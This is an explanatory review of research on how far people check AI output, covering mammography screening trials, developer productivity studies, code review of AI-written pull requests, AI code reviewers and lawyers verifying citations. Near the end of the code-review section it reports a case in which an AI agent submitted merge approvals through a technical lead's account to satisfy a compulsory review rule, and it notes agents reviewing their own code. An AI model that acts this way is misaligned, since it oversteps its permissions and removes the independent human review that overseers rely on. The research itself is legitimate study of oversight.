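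MASAI allowed only radiologists with more than two years' experience to read alone, and most had over five. They used their own judgement, recalling only 38.9% of the women whose mammograms the software ranked in roughly the riskiest 1%, despite instructions to recall all of them except for obvious false alarms. Rejecting false alarms is different from finding a tumour in an image with a low score, and the interval cancers are the only evidence of how well they did the latter. Recruitment lasted just 20 months, and Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely on AI too much over time if they learn that it is safe.

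### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

In Spain, Elías-Cabot and colleagues removed both readers from some mammograms, as AuntMinnie reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Their software classified low-risk examinations as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. All 31,301 women also had standard double reading, so the researchers could compare the two methods on the same images. The AI method reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6%, according to a summary from France's Institut national du cancer.

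The two methods together found 252 cancers. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, standard reading alone found 24 of them and the AI method alone found 54, so standard reading found 198 in total and the AI method found 228. Of the 24 that the AI method missed, 11 were in examinations that the software had cleared, so no radiologist working by that method would have seen them. Most of the 11 were subtle, and nine were in tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. Radiologists using the AI method missed the other 13, although two radiologists had read each examination.

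This design identifies individual cancers that the AI method would have missed, which MASAI could not do. But it can't compare later harm between the two methods, because when standard reading caught a cancer that the software had cleared, the woman could get treatment before the cancer could appear between screenings. A cancer that both methods missed is not recorded as a miss for either.

Since November 2021, the Capital Region of Denmark has used AI to decide whether one or two readers check each mammogram. RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* describes a retrospective analysis of the results. Without random assignment, the analysis can't fully separate the effect of AI from other changes in the women screened, the equipment or the staff.

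England began a much larger trial in November 2026. It is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). 张 (2026) reports in the Xinhua article *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* that at least one radiologist will still read every mammogram. The trial can therefore show whether one radiologist is enough for some women, but not whether AI could read any mammograms alone.

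### Why AI-drafted reports are harder to test

Radiologists also use AI to draft reports on images. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (2025), a study at Northwestern Medicine in the United States, radiologists took an average of 160 seconds to complete an X-ray report with an AI draft and 189 seconds without one. Colleagues who reviewed 800 of the reports found no significant difference in clinical accuracy. But if AI drafts led to one more faulty report in every hundred, and each took 49 minutes to correct, that would cancel the 29 seconds saved per report. A review of 800 reports is too small to rule out an increase of that size.

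Screening made a better test possible partly because the second reading is a separate step, which the hospital's image system counts. When a radiologist edits a draft report, checking is part of the writing, so nobody can remove it from half the reports without changing how they are written. MASAI's researchers could also assign women at random, and they set limits on harm before seeing any results. Besides the 20% limit on interval cancers, they planned a safety analysis after 80,000 women and could have halted the trial if detection in the AI group had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000, compared with the 6.1 actually found.

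The outcome measure is the hardest part to reproduce elsewhere. A missed breast cancer usually grows until the woman or her doctor notices it, and the cancer registry then records it even if no one suspects the original reading was wrong. But a small fracture left out of a chest X-ray report may heal without anyone learning of the mistake. To find such mistakes, researchers would have to pay another radiologist to read the images again.

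## Developers checking their own AI-written code

Programmers can check AI-written code by running it, whereas a radiologist who edits an AI-drafted report can compare it only with the image and the patient's history. Most software projects have automatic tests, short programs that compare what the code does with what it should do, and programmers can run them before anyone else sees a change. Tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for, so programmers also read the code and try it out. When they are satisfied, they submit a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before merging it into the project.

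### METR's trial in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers picked 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, from large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The tasks took about two hours each. Nearly every task was randomly assigned to either allow or forbid AI. Most of the developers who used AI worked in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and chose Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced.

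Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. A survey of these developers would therefore have wrongly shown a time saving. The formula for the share of time savings due to less checking does not apply here, because AI saved no time.

The setting was hard for AI because the projects averaged more than a million lines of code and the developers knew things about them that nobody had written down. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to smaller projects or unfamiliar code.

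Lijo reanalysed METR's public data and reproduced the 19% figure, which describes the typical task. Total hours rose by 24%. Lijo calculated that AI could have sped up anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

METR's measure of time is unusually suitable for studying checking because it includes the fixes developers made after a colleague reviewed the pull request. Developers who skipped a check and had their work sent back therefore did not appear faster. The measure leaves out the colleague's own time and any bugs that nobody noticed.

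### How long the developers spent checking

The developers recorded their screens, and Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of the recordings in steps of about ten seconds. This is the most direct measurement of checking in the studies discussed here. In 44 usable recordings of tasks where AI was allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, or roughly 11 minutes of a two-hour task.

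These developers do not seem to have over-trusted the AI's code, even though they misjudged how AI affected their speed. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and just over half said they often had to make major changes to it. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw the code away and wrote it by hand.

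Reviewing AI output can't explain the whole slowdown. A task that took 100 minutes by hand took about 119 with AI, including about 11 minutes of review and clean-up. Even if developers had skipped both without causing problems later, the task would still have taken about 108 minutes.

However, the 9% doesn't cover all checking. Becker and colleagues counted testing and debugging separately, and developers presumably spent part of that time finding out whether AI-written code worked. The recordings also provide no equivalent figure for unaided work, in which people check their code as they type it. The recordings therefore don't show whether AI increased or reduced checking overall.

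Lijo treats time spent on fixes after review as the data's closest measure of missed errors. On the 230 tasks with a recorded figure, developers spent an average of 14.9 minutes on these fixes when AI was allowed and 9.7 minutes when it was not. The 5.2-minute difference was not statistically significant (interval from 0.6 minutes less to 12.1 minutes more with AI). The result is compatible with no extra errors, but also with extra repair time equal to a tenth of a two-hour task. Lijo's model of over-trust predicts more repairs with AI, but he does not count this result as evidence for it. Becker and colleagues saw no obvious drop in the quality of the pull requests.

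### When developers would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that can write and test code with little supervision. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 others joined. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Developers | Change in task time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
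| Ten who returned, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimates moved towards a speed-up, although both new intervals include zero. METR believes AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

Some developers had declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR that they chose not to submit some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it, because they might have to do them by hand. Another completed none of their assigned no-AI tasks. The refusals and missing tasks probably made the measured speed-up too low.

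Some developers also reported that the quality of their finished work, such as how many tests they wrote, differed depending on whether they could use AI. METR does not say in which direction. If developers wrote fewer tests with AI, part of the time they saved came from doing less checking. If they wrote more, the trial understated how much time AI saved at equal quality.

Agents also made time harder to record. Suppose an agent takes half an hour to fix a bug, and the developer spends that time reviewing code from another agent. That half hour could count towards the first task, the second or both. Developers told METR that they often did unrelated work while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

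Recordings from the first trial allow a rough estimate of how much of the change could have come from less reviewing. For a task that takes 100 minutes by hand, the time with AI fell from 119 minutes in the first trial to 82 minutes for the returning developers. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 11 of the 119 minutes, so stopping it entirely would account for less than a third of the 37-minute drop. Both times are uncertain estimates, however, and only ten of the original developers returned. The comparison also doesn't show how much checking the newer code needed. Agents can write long changes, and reading one carefully might take far more than 11 minutes.

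METR's more recent work does not settle the question. Its fixed-task pilot from November 2026 compared two AI models and had no group working without AI. In July, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) estimated that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and he assumed that each line is as good and as concise as code written before 2025. That assumption could be wrong if developers now check their code less. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the analysis.

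### Whether the next developer pays for the time saved

Developers can also save time by leaving code that works but is hard to understand, which makes more work for whoever has to change it next. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Echoes of AI* with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers.

In the first phase, participants added a feature to a small recipe-search application. The median time was 30.7% shorter for those who used AI. Borg and colleagues let people who liked working with AI use it in this phase, rather than assigning it at random, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the two groups.

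In the second phase, 75 new developers each received one of these programs and had to extend it without AI. This time the assignment was random. Those who received AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, and those who received code written without AI took 173. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56). The finished programs scored about the same on an automatic measure of code quality, and median test coverage was 70% in both groups. Borg works for CodeScene, the company that sells the quality measure, but the completion times do not depend on that measure.

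Within its setting, the experiment is strong evidence against a large amount of hidden extra maintenance work. It timed the developers who would have had to do that work, and random assignment made it unlikely that the better programmers all received the same kind of code. These developers could not ask an AI tool to explain a confusing program, so they should have been slower if the first group had saved time by writing messy code, but they were not.

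A smaller slowdown remains possible, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes faster with AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower. Borg and colleagues had planned for at least 128 people in the second phase, but they had 75, which gave them only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. About half of all participants took breaks, so the researchers had to rely on many participants' own estimates of their working time.

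The experiment did not measure escaped errors. Borg and colleagues counted only programs that passed a set of acceptance tests, which check that the software does what the customer asked for. Developers who had neither read nor tested their code would often have failed and been excluded. The tests don't seem to have excluded many more AI users than others, since 32% of those invited to work with AI submitted a valid program, compared with 36% of those invited to work without it. But the tests set a minimum standard that many workplaces lack.

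Some participants seem to have relied more on tests than on reading the code. One who used Cursor described approving the AI's changes, asking it to fix any errors and feeling "more like a product manager than a programmer". The two who added the most code with AI ran the tests 54 and 287 times, and their programs received the highest quality scores in the first phase. Good tests may be able to replace some of this reading without harm, but nobody recorded how much of the code these participants read.

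Other drawbacks could take longer to appear than the experiment allowed. The application had about 2,500 lines of code, a tiny fraction of the size of the projects in METR's trial. Four AI users added more than 2,000 lines each, while nobody working without AI added more than 660. Much of the longest submission consisted of comments, tests and a ready-made library, but maintainers would still have much more to read if a project grew this way for years. Borg and colleagues cite a study by He and colleagues of 806 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Projects that adopted Cursor produced code faster, but their code also became more complex and triggered more warnings from automatic analysis.

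Borg and colleagues did not test security, but they mention earlier research in which developers with AI assistants tended to write less secure code. They ran the experiment in late 2024, before coding agents became common, and nobody in the first phase handed the whole task to an agent.

### How often developers say they check

Sonar surveyed more than 1,100 professional developers for its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026). Although 96% did not fully trust AI-written code, only 48% said they always checked it before committing it (recording it in the project's history). Sonar puts AI's share of committed code at 42%.

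Sonar has a commercial reason to stress how much AI code goes unchecked. It sells SonarQube, a program that scans code for faults, and one chapter of the report presents SonarQube as the "essential verification layer" for AI code. This doesn't make the answers false.

ITPro reported that fewer than half of developers review AI code before committing it, but the 52% who do not always check would include someone who checks nine changes out of ten. If the trust and checking figures describe the same respondents, at least 48% neither fully trust AI code nor always check it. These developers aren't necessarily careless, since Lijo's model of checking suggests that it can make sense to skip a check on code you have doubts about if a bug would do little harm, as in a script that someone will run once and delete.

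Developers may not always have reread their own code before committing it in the past either. Sonar gives no figure from before AI, so it is impossible to say whether AI has reduced checking. Other survey answers point to more work. For example, 38% said that reviewing AI code takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's. Sonar's *State of Code report series* also found that developers face similar amounts of tedious work whether or not they use AI often, as would happen if checking and fixing replaced some of the typing.

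In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional software engineers who used AI, first in October 2024 and again in April 2025. Ninety-five people answered both surveys. They rated whether AI led them to spend more or less time on six kinds of work, from 1 (much less) to 5 (much more), with 3 meaning no change.

By the second survey, 82% said they spent less time writing code. None of the six ratings changed significantly on its own, but Vella and Blincoe found a statistically significant shift towards verification. The average rating for reviewing, testing and debugging exceeded the average for designing, writing and restructuring code by 0.26 points in the first survey and 0.53 in the second.

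Even after this shift, the engineers didn't report, on average, spending more time on verification than they would have without AI. Their average rating for reviewing, testing and debugging rose from 2.77 to 2.92, still just below "no change", while they thought they spent much less time writing code. These ratings may leave out some checking. Vella and Blincoe suggest that engineers may not count deciding whether to accept an AI suggestion as "reviewing" or "testing".

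In the written answers, some engineers described checking less than before and others more. One recalled using the tools six months earlier "a lot more cautiously with a lot more fact checking". Another was now spending more time asking whether the code was correct, secure and easy to maintain. Engineers may become less cautious because the tools have improved or because a long run of good results has led them to trust the tools too much, and the survey can't distinguish between these causes.

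All of these answers depend on people's own estimates of how they spend their time. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged AI's effect on their speed by almost 40 percentage points, even though they had logged their hours on every task.

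## Code review by colleagues, and what fails after release

A colleague who reviews a pull request sees which lines the author added or removed, comments on them, and then approves the change or asks for revisions. Reviewers look for bugs and learn how the new code works, which helps when they have to repair it later. On GitHub, a project can block any merge that lacks an approval from someone other than the author.

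Studies that time developers working with AI usually leave out the reviewer's time. Suppose a change takes the author 100 minutes by hand and the reviewer 20. With AI the author needs 70 minutes, so a study that times only the author would report 30 minutes saved. If the new code is longer and the reviewer now needs 40 minutes, the team saves only 10. If the reviewer approves the code without reading it, the team saves 50, but whether that is a real gain depends on how many bugs the reviewer would have caught.

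### Twice as many changes per reviewer

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers there, from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026, the average developer was submitting about twice as many pull requests as in early 2025. The company's total had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold.

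The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that a person approved without comment stayed at about half. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

Reviewers still did more work in total. If the earlier shares describe early 2025, people were commenting on about 1.7 times as many pull requests a month by the end, because there were so many more to review. But the number that no person reviewed had grown about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer may read a change carefully, find nothing wrong and approve it without comment, so these records don't show how many changes people approved unread.

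### Longer reviews at 718 firms

Chen and Stratton (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* that reviews grew longer after firms adopted AI agents. Their data cover 718 firms, which adopted AI coding tools at different times or not at all. They compared changes at firms that had adopted a tool with changes over the same months at firms that had not, a method called staggered difference-in-differences. This comparison cancels out anything that affects all firms alike, such as a slow holiday month.

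After firms adopted coding agents, their developers submitted 23% more pull requests. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revisions. The number of finished tasks in the firms' project-tracking software did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%.

The increase in revision requests is the best evidence that colleagues now check more, since reviewers who had stopped reading would be unlikely to ask for more revisions. It also suggests that firms gain less from AI than a study of code authors' time would imply. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, similarly found that the gains shrink between writing and release. AI tools, including autonomous agents, raised the number of commits by 180% but the number of releases by only 30%. The researchers attribute this gap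 to human bottlenecks.

Reviewers with a long queue may read some changes closely and let others through unread, much as Bartolucci and Vivo's queueing model predicts. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merge. Yet the share of all pull requests at the company that drew any human comment nearly halved.

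*Software Engineering Benchmarks Report '26* (2026), from the engineering analytics company LinearB, covers 8.1 million pull requests and suggests that reviewers go through AI-assisted code quickly once they start. At the 75th percentile, the value that three-quarters of pull requests stay below, AI-assisted changes had 408 lines and unassisted ones 157. By the same measure, AI-assisted changes waited longer for a reviewer (496 minutes versus 201), but their reviews were shorter (194 minutes versus 252).

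Dividing these figures suggests that AI-assisted code got about 30% as much review time per line as other code. The comparison is rough because the pull request at the 75th percentile for size may not be the one at the 75th percentile for review time. Review time also includes time spent waiting for the author to reply, so none of these records measures how long anyone spent reading the code.

### A 31% rise without a starting point

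Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) reports the most alarming figures, drawn from two years of records on 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. As teams went from low to high AI use, they merged 31.3% more pull requests without review by a person or an AI. Incidents, meaning failures in released software, rose by 242.7% per pull request.

Faros sells engineering analytics, and its report recommends the kind of monitoring those products provide. The company compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. It had no control group, so the results include the effects of anything else that changed between those quarters, such as layoffs or a new product. Faros also reported only measures with a statistically significant link to AI use, which leaves out anything that stayed the same.

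The report doesn't give the share of pull requests that skipped review to begin with. A 31.3% rise would bring a share of 2% to 2.6%, or a share of 30% to 39%. Faros may also mean that the number of unreviewed pull requests rose by 31.3%, rather than their share. Developers in its data merged 16.2% more pull requests each, so in that case the share rose by only about 13%.

By other measures, reviewers in the same data were working harder. Comments per pull request rose by 25%, and the median time in review rose more than fivefold. Faros warns that some of the extra comments came from AI reviewers, which reviewed a quarter of the pull requests in this dataset and none in its previous one.

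### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

Whether reviewers relax their standards would be easier to see by following the same people over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tracked 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents in public GitHub projects. They put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths.

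Reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth and 42.4% in the last, a rise of 14.5 percentage points. Most other reviews contained comments but no verdict. The share of reviews that asked for changes halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79. When Yu and colleagues instead compared the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose by 6.7 points.

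Yu and colleagues considered three explanations: reviewers may have learned that the agents' code was reliable, given in to a growing backlog, or fallen into the habit of approving. They favour habit, because reviewers who had merely gained justified trust would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before.

That argument is weak, because in Lijo's model of checking, a well-informed person also checks less when the drafts improve, without letting more errors through. Better code also gives a reviewer less to comment on. The reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most, but any of the three explanations would produce that pattern. The data don't measure the code's quality, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that approving more of it would be rational if the agents had improved.

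Two other findings suggest that improvement is not the full explanation. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, although experienced reviewers may also have learned which jobs to give an agent. Also, in January 2025 reviewers in these projects approved agents' code 7 points less often than people's, and by June they approved it 10 points more often. About half of that swing came from a fall in approvals of human code, so reviewers did not become more lenient with everyone.

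*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same data by the same lead author, weakens the case for habit. It examines the wording of 10,104 comments. Losing interest might have made reviewers' comments vaguer, but the comments were about as likely to name specific code and ask for action at the end as at the start. Their average length was about 17.5 words in both the first and last tenths. Reviewers commented less often over time, but as far as the wording shows, they were no less careful.

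### Public projects that began reviewing agents' code

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found by contrast that human review of agents' code became more common. In mid-2025, public GitHub projects merged more than half of agents' pull requests without any human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the steady rate of about 14% for human code. The typical time to merge an agent's change also rose, from about 20 minutes to two to three hours.

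Both trends can be real, because Agarwal and colleagues measured whether anyone reviewed a change, while Yu and colleagues studied people who were already reviewing. The periods also barely overlap, since the habituation data end in July 2025.

In projects that merged some changes without review, maintainers seem to have chosen which ones to skip. They left 69% of the agents' test changes unreviewed, but only 25% of the agents' bug fixes. A faulty test usually does less direct harm than a faulty bug fix, so this looks more like a judgment about risk than a general loss of interest in reviewing.

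The amount of independent checking that agents' code receives depends on how one classifies the person who gave the agent the task. The table shows who reviewed merged changes, averaged across projects. The unreviewed shares are higher than the latest monthly rates because they cover the whole period and give every project equal weight.

| People who took part in the review | Agents' pull requests | Human pull requests |
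|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the agent counts as the author and the person who ran it as an independent reviewer, 65.5% of agents' changes had independent review, compared with 48.0% of human changes. The share for agents' changes drops to 25.4% if the agent counts as only a tool, because the person who ran it is then checking their own work.

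The second reading is more useful for a study of time savings. A developer who wrote code by hand also checked it before a colleague saw it. The person running the agent now does that first check, but the colleague's review has often disappeared. However, public projects often rely on volunteers and may have only one active maintainer, so these shares may not apply to firms.

### Bugs, incidents and reverts

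To find out whether less review does harm, researchers need to know what went wrong after the merge. They have measured this with bug and incident reports, the amount of later work on the code, and reverts, in which developers undo a merged change.

Faros's incident figures are hard to reconcile. Monthly incidents rose by 57.9%, while merges per developer rose by 16.2%. If the number of developers stayed the same, incidents per pull request would have risen by about 36%, far less than the reported 242.7%. One possible reason is that Faros averages each team's percentage change, which lets a few teams that started with very few incidents dominate the result. The bug figures are more consistent. Bugs per developer rose by 54%, which implies a rise of about 33% per pull request, and Faros reports 28.7%.

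The average pull request also grew by 51.3%. If these averages describe the same teams, bugs per changed line fell by about 15%. That would be an improvement only if the extra lines did something useful, since bugs affect users regardless of how much code surrounds them. Faros says it plans to examine whether larger pull requests explain most of the increase in bugs.

At the company that aimed to double output, He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, even though people reviewed a smaller share of the code. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, authors were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature.

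These measures are coarse because they miss bugs that nobody has found, and a developer may repair a fault without formally reverting the change that caused it. Bug fixes per developer also rose to 2.6 times their earlier number, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers couldn't tell whether those fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. As in the Swedish screening trial, people checked less and the measured errors did not rise, but the company had no random assignment and no registry to record what reviewers missed.

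*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compares 33,596 pull requests from five agents with 4,027 from people, all submitted to public projects between December 2024 and July 2025. Kraishan followed the merged pull requests for 90 days and counted how many were reverted.

The last column of the table comes from a different sample. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 merged pull requests from agents and, in 79% of them, found no sign that a person had edited the code or given feedback that led to changes.

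| Author of the change | Merged changes followed | Reverted within 90 days | Visible human feedback or edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% | 1 of 167 |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% | 25 of 107 |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% | 29 of 49 |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% | 1 of 33 |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% | Very few inspected |
| People | About 3,000 | 11.5% | Not inspected |

Developers reverted Codex's changes about half as often as changes written by people, and Devin's about a quarter more often. The other three agents' revert rates did not differ significantly from the human rate. The favourable result for agents as a group depends on Codex, which wrote three-quarters of the merged changes. Without Codex, the agents' combined revert rate is about 13%, slightly above the human rate.

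Codex had almost no visible human involvement and the fewest reverts, while Copilot had a lot of human involvement and about as many reverts as human-written code. This doesn't mean that review is useless, because developers may give Codex small, well-defined jobs that need little discussion and rarely fail. They may also read its code before opening a pull request, a check that GitHub doesn't record.

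Kraishan counted a change as reverted if a later commit to its most-edited file had a message describing a revert. That method misses rewrites whose commit messages don't mention a revert, and it could count the reversal of someone else's change to the same file. The human changes came from 810 projects, while the Codex changes came from a wider set of projects. Projects with less activity, or fewer users to complain, would revert a smaller share of changes, whether people or Codex wrote them.

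The two studies that measured churn, or how much code gets rewritten, define it differently, so their results may not be as contradictory as they seem. Faros divides the lines developers delete by the lines they add, and found that this ratio rose 861%. As the company points out, removing an old system would raise the ratio even if the team had made no mistakes. Kraishan counted later commits to the most-edited file, relative to the size of the original change, and found no agent whose code needed more follow-up work than human code.

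Kraishan also searched the code for patterns that often signal security problems, such as passwords written into the program. These patterns appeared in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of human ones. Claude Code was an exception at 9.5%, perhaps partly because its typical change was about eight times as long as the others. A pattern search can't confirm that any of this code was unsafe.

Code that is getting harder to maintain may not cause a revert for years. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) examined projects whose first AI coding tool was an agent. A measure of how hard the code is to follow rose by 53% after adoption in projects without written instructions for AI tools, and by 27% in projects that had them. The instructions may not explain the gap, because more disciplined teams may be more likely to write them. Still, the size of this problem seems to vary widely between teams.

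### The Amazon outages

Individual failures could show more directly what happens when nobody checks AI-written code. The best-known possible example is a series of outages on Amazon's retail website in March 2026. One lasted six hours and blocked checkout and account access for millions of customers, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. Internal documents described a "trend of incidents" and mentioned "Gen-AI assisted changes". Amazon said that only one incident involved AI tools and that faulty AI-written code was not the root cause of that incident.

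Fortune (2026) described a reported email in which an Amazon executive planned to have more senior engineers approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon said the meeting on the agenda was a regular weekly one. The plan suggests that managers thought more checking would help, but it doesn't show that anyone had skipped a review before the outages. Showing that would require a record of which change caused the failure, whether AI wrote it, and who had read it.

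### Whether AI reviewers replace human checks

An AI reviewer reads a pull request and comments on it, often within minutes. Until recently, such comments were only advice. GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (September 2026) that Copilot's approval can count towards the approvals a project requires before a merge, though the feature is off by default.

AI tools have already taken over part of code review, for code written by people as well as by agents. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared agents' and people's pull requests in the same projects. Among pull requests with a recorded review, AI tools were the only reviewers for 57.6% of the agents' and 52.9% of the people's. About a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to the agent, so a count of human comments partly measures how often people tell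 an agent what to do.

AI reviewers raise a narrower range of issues than people do. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied 278,790 review conversations in 300 public projects. More than 95% of the AI reviewers' comments pointed out defects or suggested improvements to the code. Human reviewers did this too, but also asked what a change was for, discussed how to test it and explained the project's conventions.

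Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. Many of the AI suggestions may have been wrong or trivial, and developers may also find it easier to ignore a machine than a colleague. When an AI reviewer started a conversation, the conversation ended after that first comment in 85% to 87% of cases, so usually nobody explained why they had rejected or accepted it.

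Merge rates are no better as a test. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that projects merged 45.2% of the pull requests that only AI had commented on and 68.4% of those that only people had commented on. The AI reviewers may have given less useful feedback, or maintainers may never have been interested in those changes.

A second study by the same group, *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), followed 207 projects from before AI review until after AI agents began reviewing. In projects that introduced AI reviewers gradually, or moved quickly to agents, decisions came faster for the same amount of code. The researchers found no matching improvement in review quality, and most combinations of human and AI reviewers had more warning signs than human review alone.

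The study measured warning signs, not bugs. The main one was that a single reviewer had handled at least half of an author's pull requests, which the researchers treat as a sign of narrow feedback. An AI tool that reviews every change will trigger this warning automatically. The study therefore doesn't show that AI reviewers let more errors through, although one tool that reviews everything could miss the same kind of fault every time.

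The conversations show more clearly how human checking can shrink. When an agent started the review or several agents took part, the agents usually summarized the change and a person replied with one short comment. One project merged a change after a reviewer wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me." The reviewer may have read the code as well as the summary, but hadn't confirmed that the change fixed the bug.

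Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an AI agent reviewed code written by an agent, and in 94% of them the reviewer had written the code itself. An agent can notice its own slips on a second pass, but it may repeat a misunderstanding of what the code was supposed to do.

A fair test would randomly assign code changes to a human reviewer, an AI reviewer or both, then count the bugs that surface over the following months. Researchers would have to confirm that a person had done each review recorded as human. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a startup where 27% of the merges made under a compulsory review rule had no approval except one that an AI agent had submitted through the technical lead's account.

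## Lawyers and the checking of citations

A lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for every citation in it, whichever tool was used to draft it. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, this duty comes in the United States from Rule 11 of the federal courts' procedural rules and from American Bar Association guidance. Lawyers cite earlier court decisions as authority for their arguments, so a judge who relies on a false citation may apply law that doesn't exist.

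Generative AI sometimes invents court cases, complete with names, courts and dates. Lawyers call these and other false statements by AI models hallucinations. An invented case that gets past checking is an unusually clear error. Doctors can disagree about whether a note leaves out something important, but a lawyer with a legal database can usually find out in minutes whether a case exists.

Checking whether a real decision supports the lawyer's point takes longer, because someone has to read the decision. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a study of AI models as citation checkers, suggests that the models can save reviewers time by separating easy citations from those that need a close reading. It questions whether an AI check that skips the close reading is an adequate safeguard.

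### Two trials with law students

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) describes the first randomised trial of AI help with legal work. In the summer of 2023, 59 law students at the University of Minnesota each did four tasks typical of a junior lawyer's work, two with GPT-4 and two without AI. They first watched about two hours of training videos on using GPT-4. The researchers graded each piece of work on a four-point scale without knowing whether the student had used GPT-4 for it.

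| Task | What students received | Minutes without GPT-4 | Minutes with GPT-4 | Time saved | Change in grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to a court | The elements of each legal claim | 161 | 122 | 24% | +0.17 |
| Contract with a house painter | The main terms | 70 | 48 | 32% | +0.24 |
| Section of an employee handbook | No statutes, so they had to find the law | 37 | 29 | 21% | +0.07 |
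| Memo to a client | Four court decisions | 244 | 216 | 12% | −0.07 |

All four time savings were statistically significant, but the only significant improvement in grades was on the contract task. For the client memo, the confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.34 points to a gain of 0.18, so GPT-4 may have lowered grades by as much as about the difference between a B and a B−. Readers also can't tell from a single grade whether a student lost points for a false citation or for weak writing. Only the handbook task required legal research, so the trial barely tested whether students would catch an invented case.

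A second trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), by Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, compared two newer tools. OpenAI's o1-preview model works through a problem before answering, while Vincent AI retrieves legal sources and bases its answers on them. According to Needham's *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* (2025), 127 students each did six tasks, two with each tool and two without AI. The table takes the count without AI from vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025) and the other results from LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025).

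| | No AI | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved, in five of the six tasks | – | 14% to 37% | 12% to 28% |
| Improvement in quality, in four of the six tasks | – | 8% to 15% | 10% to 28% |
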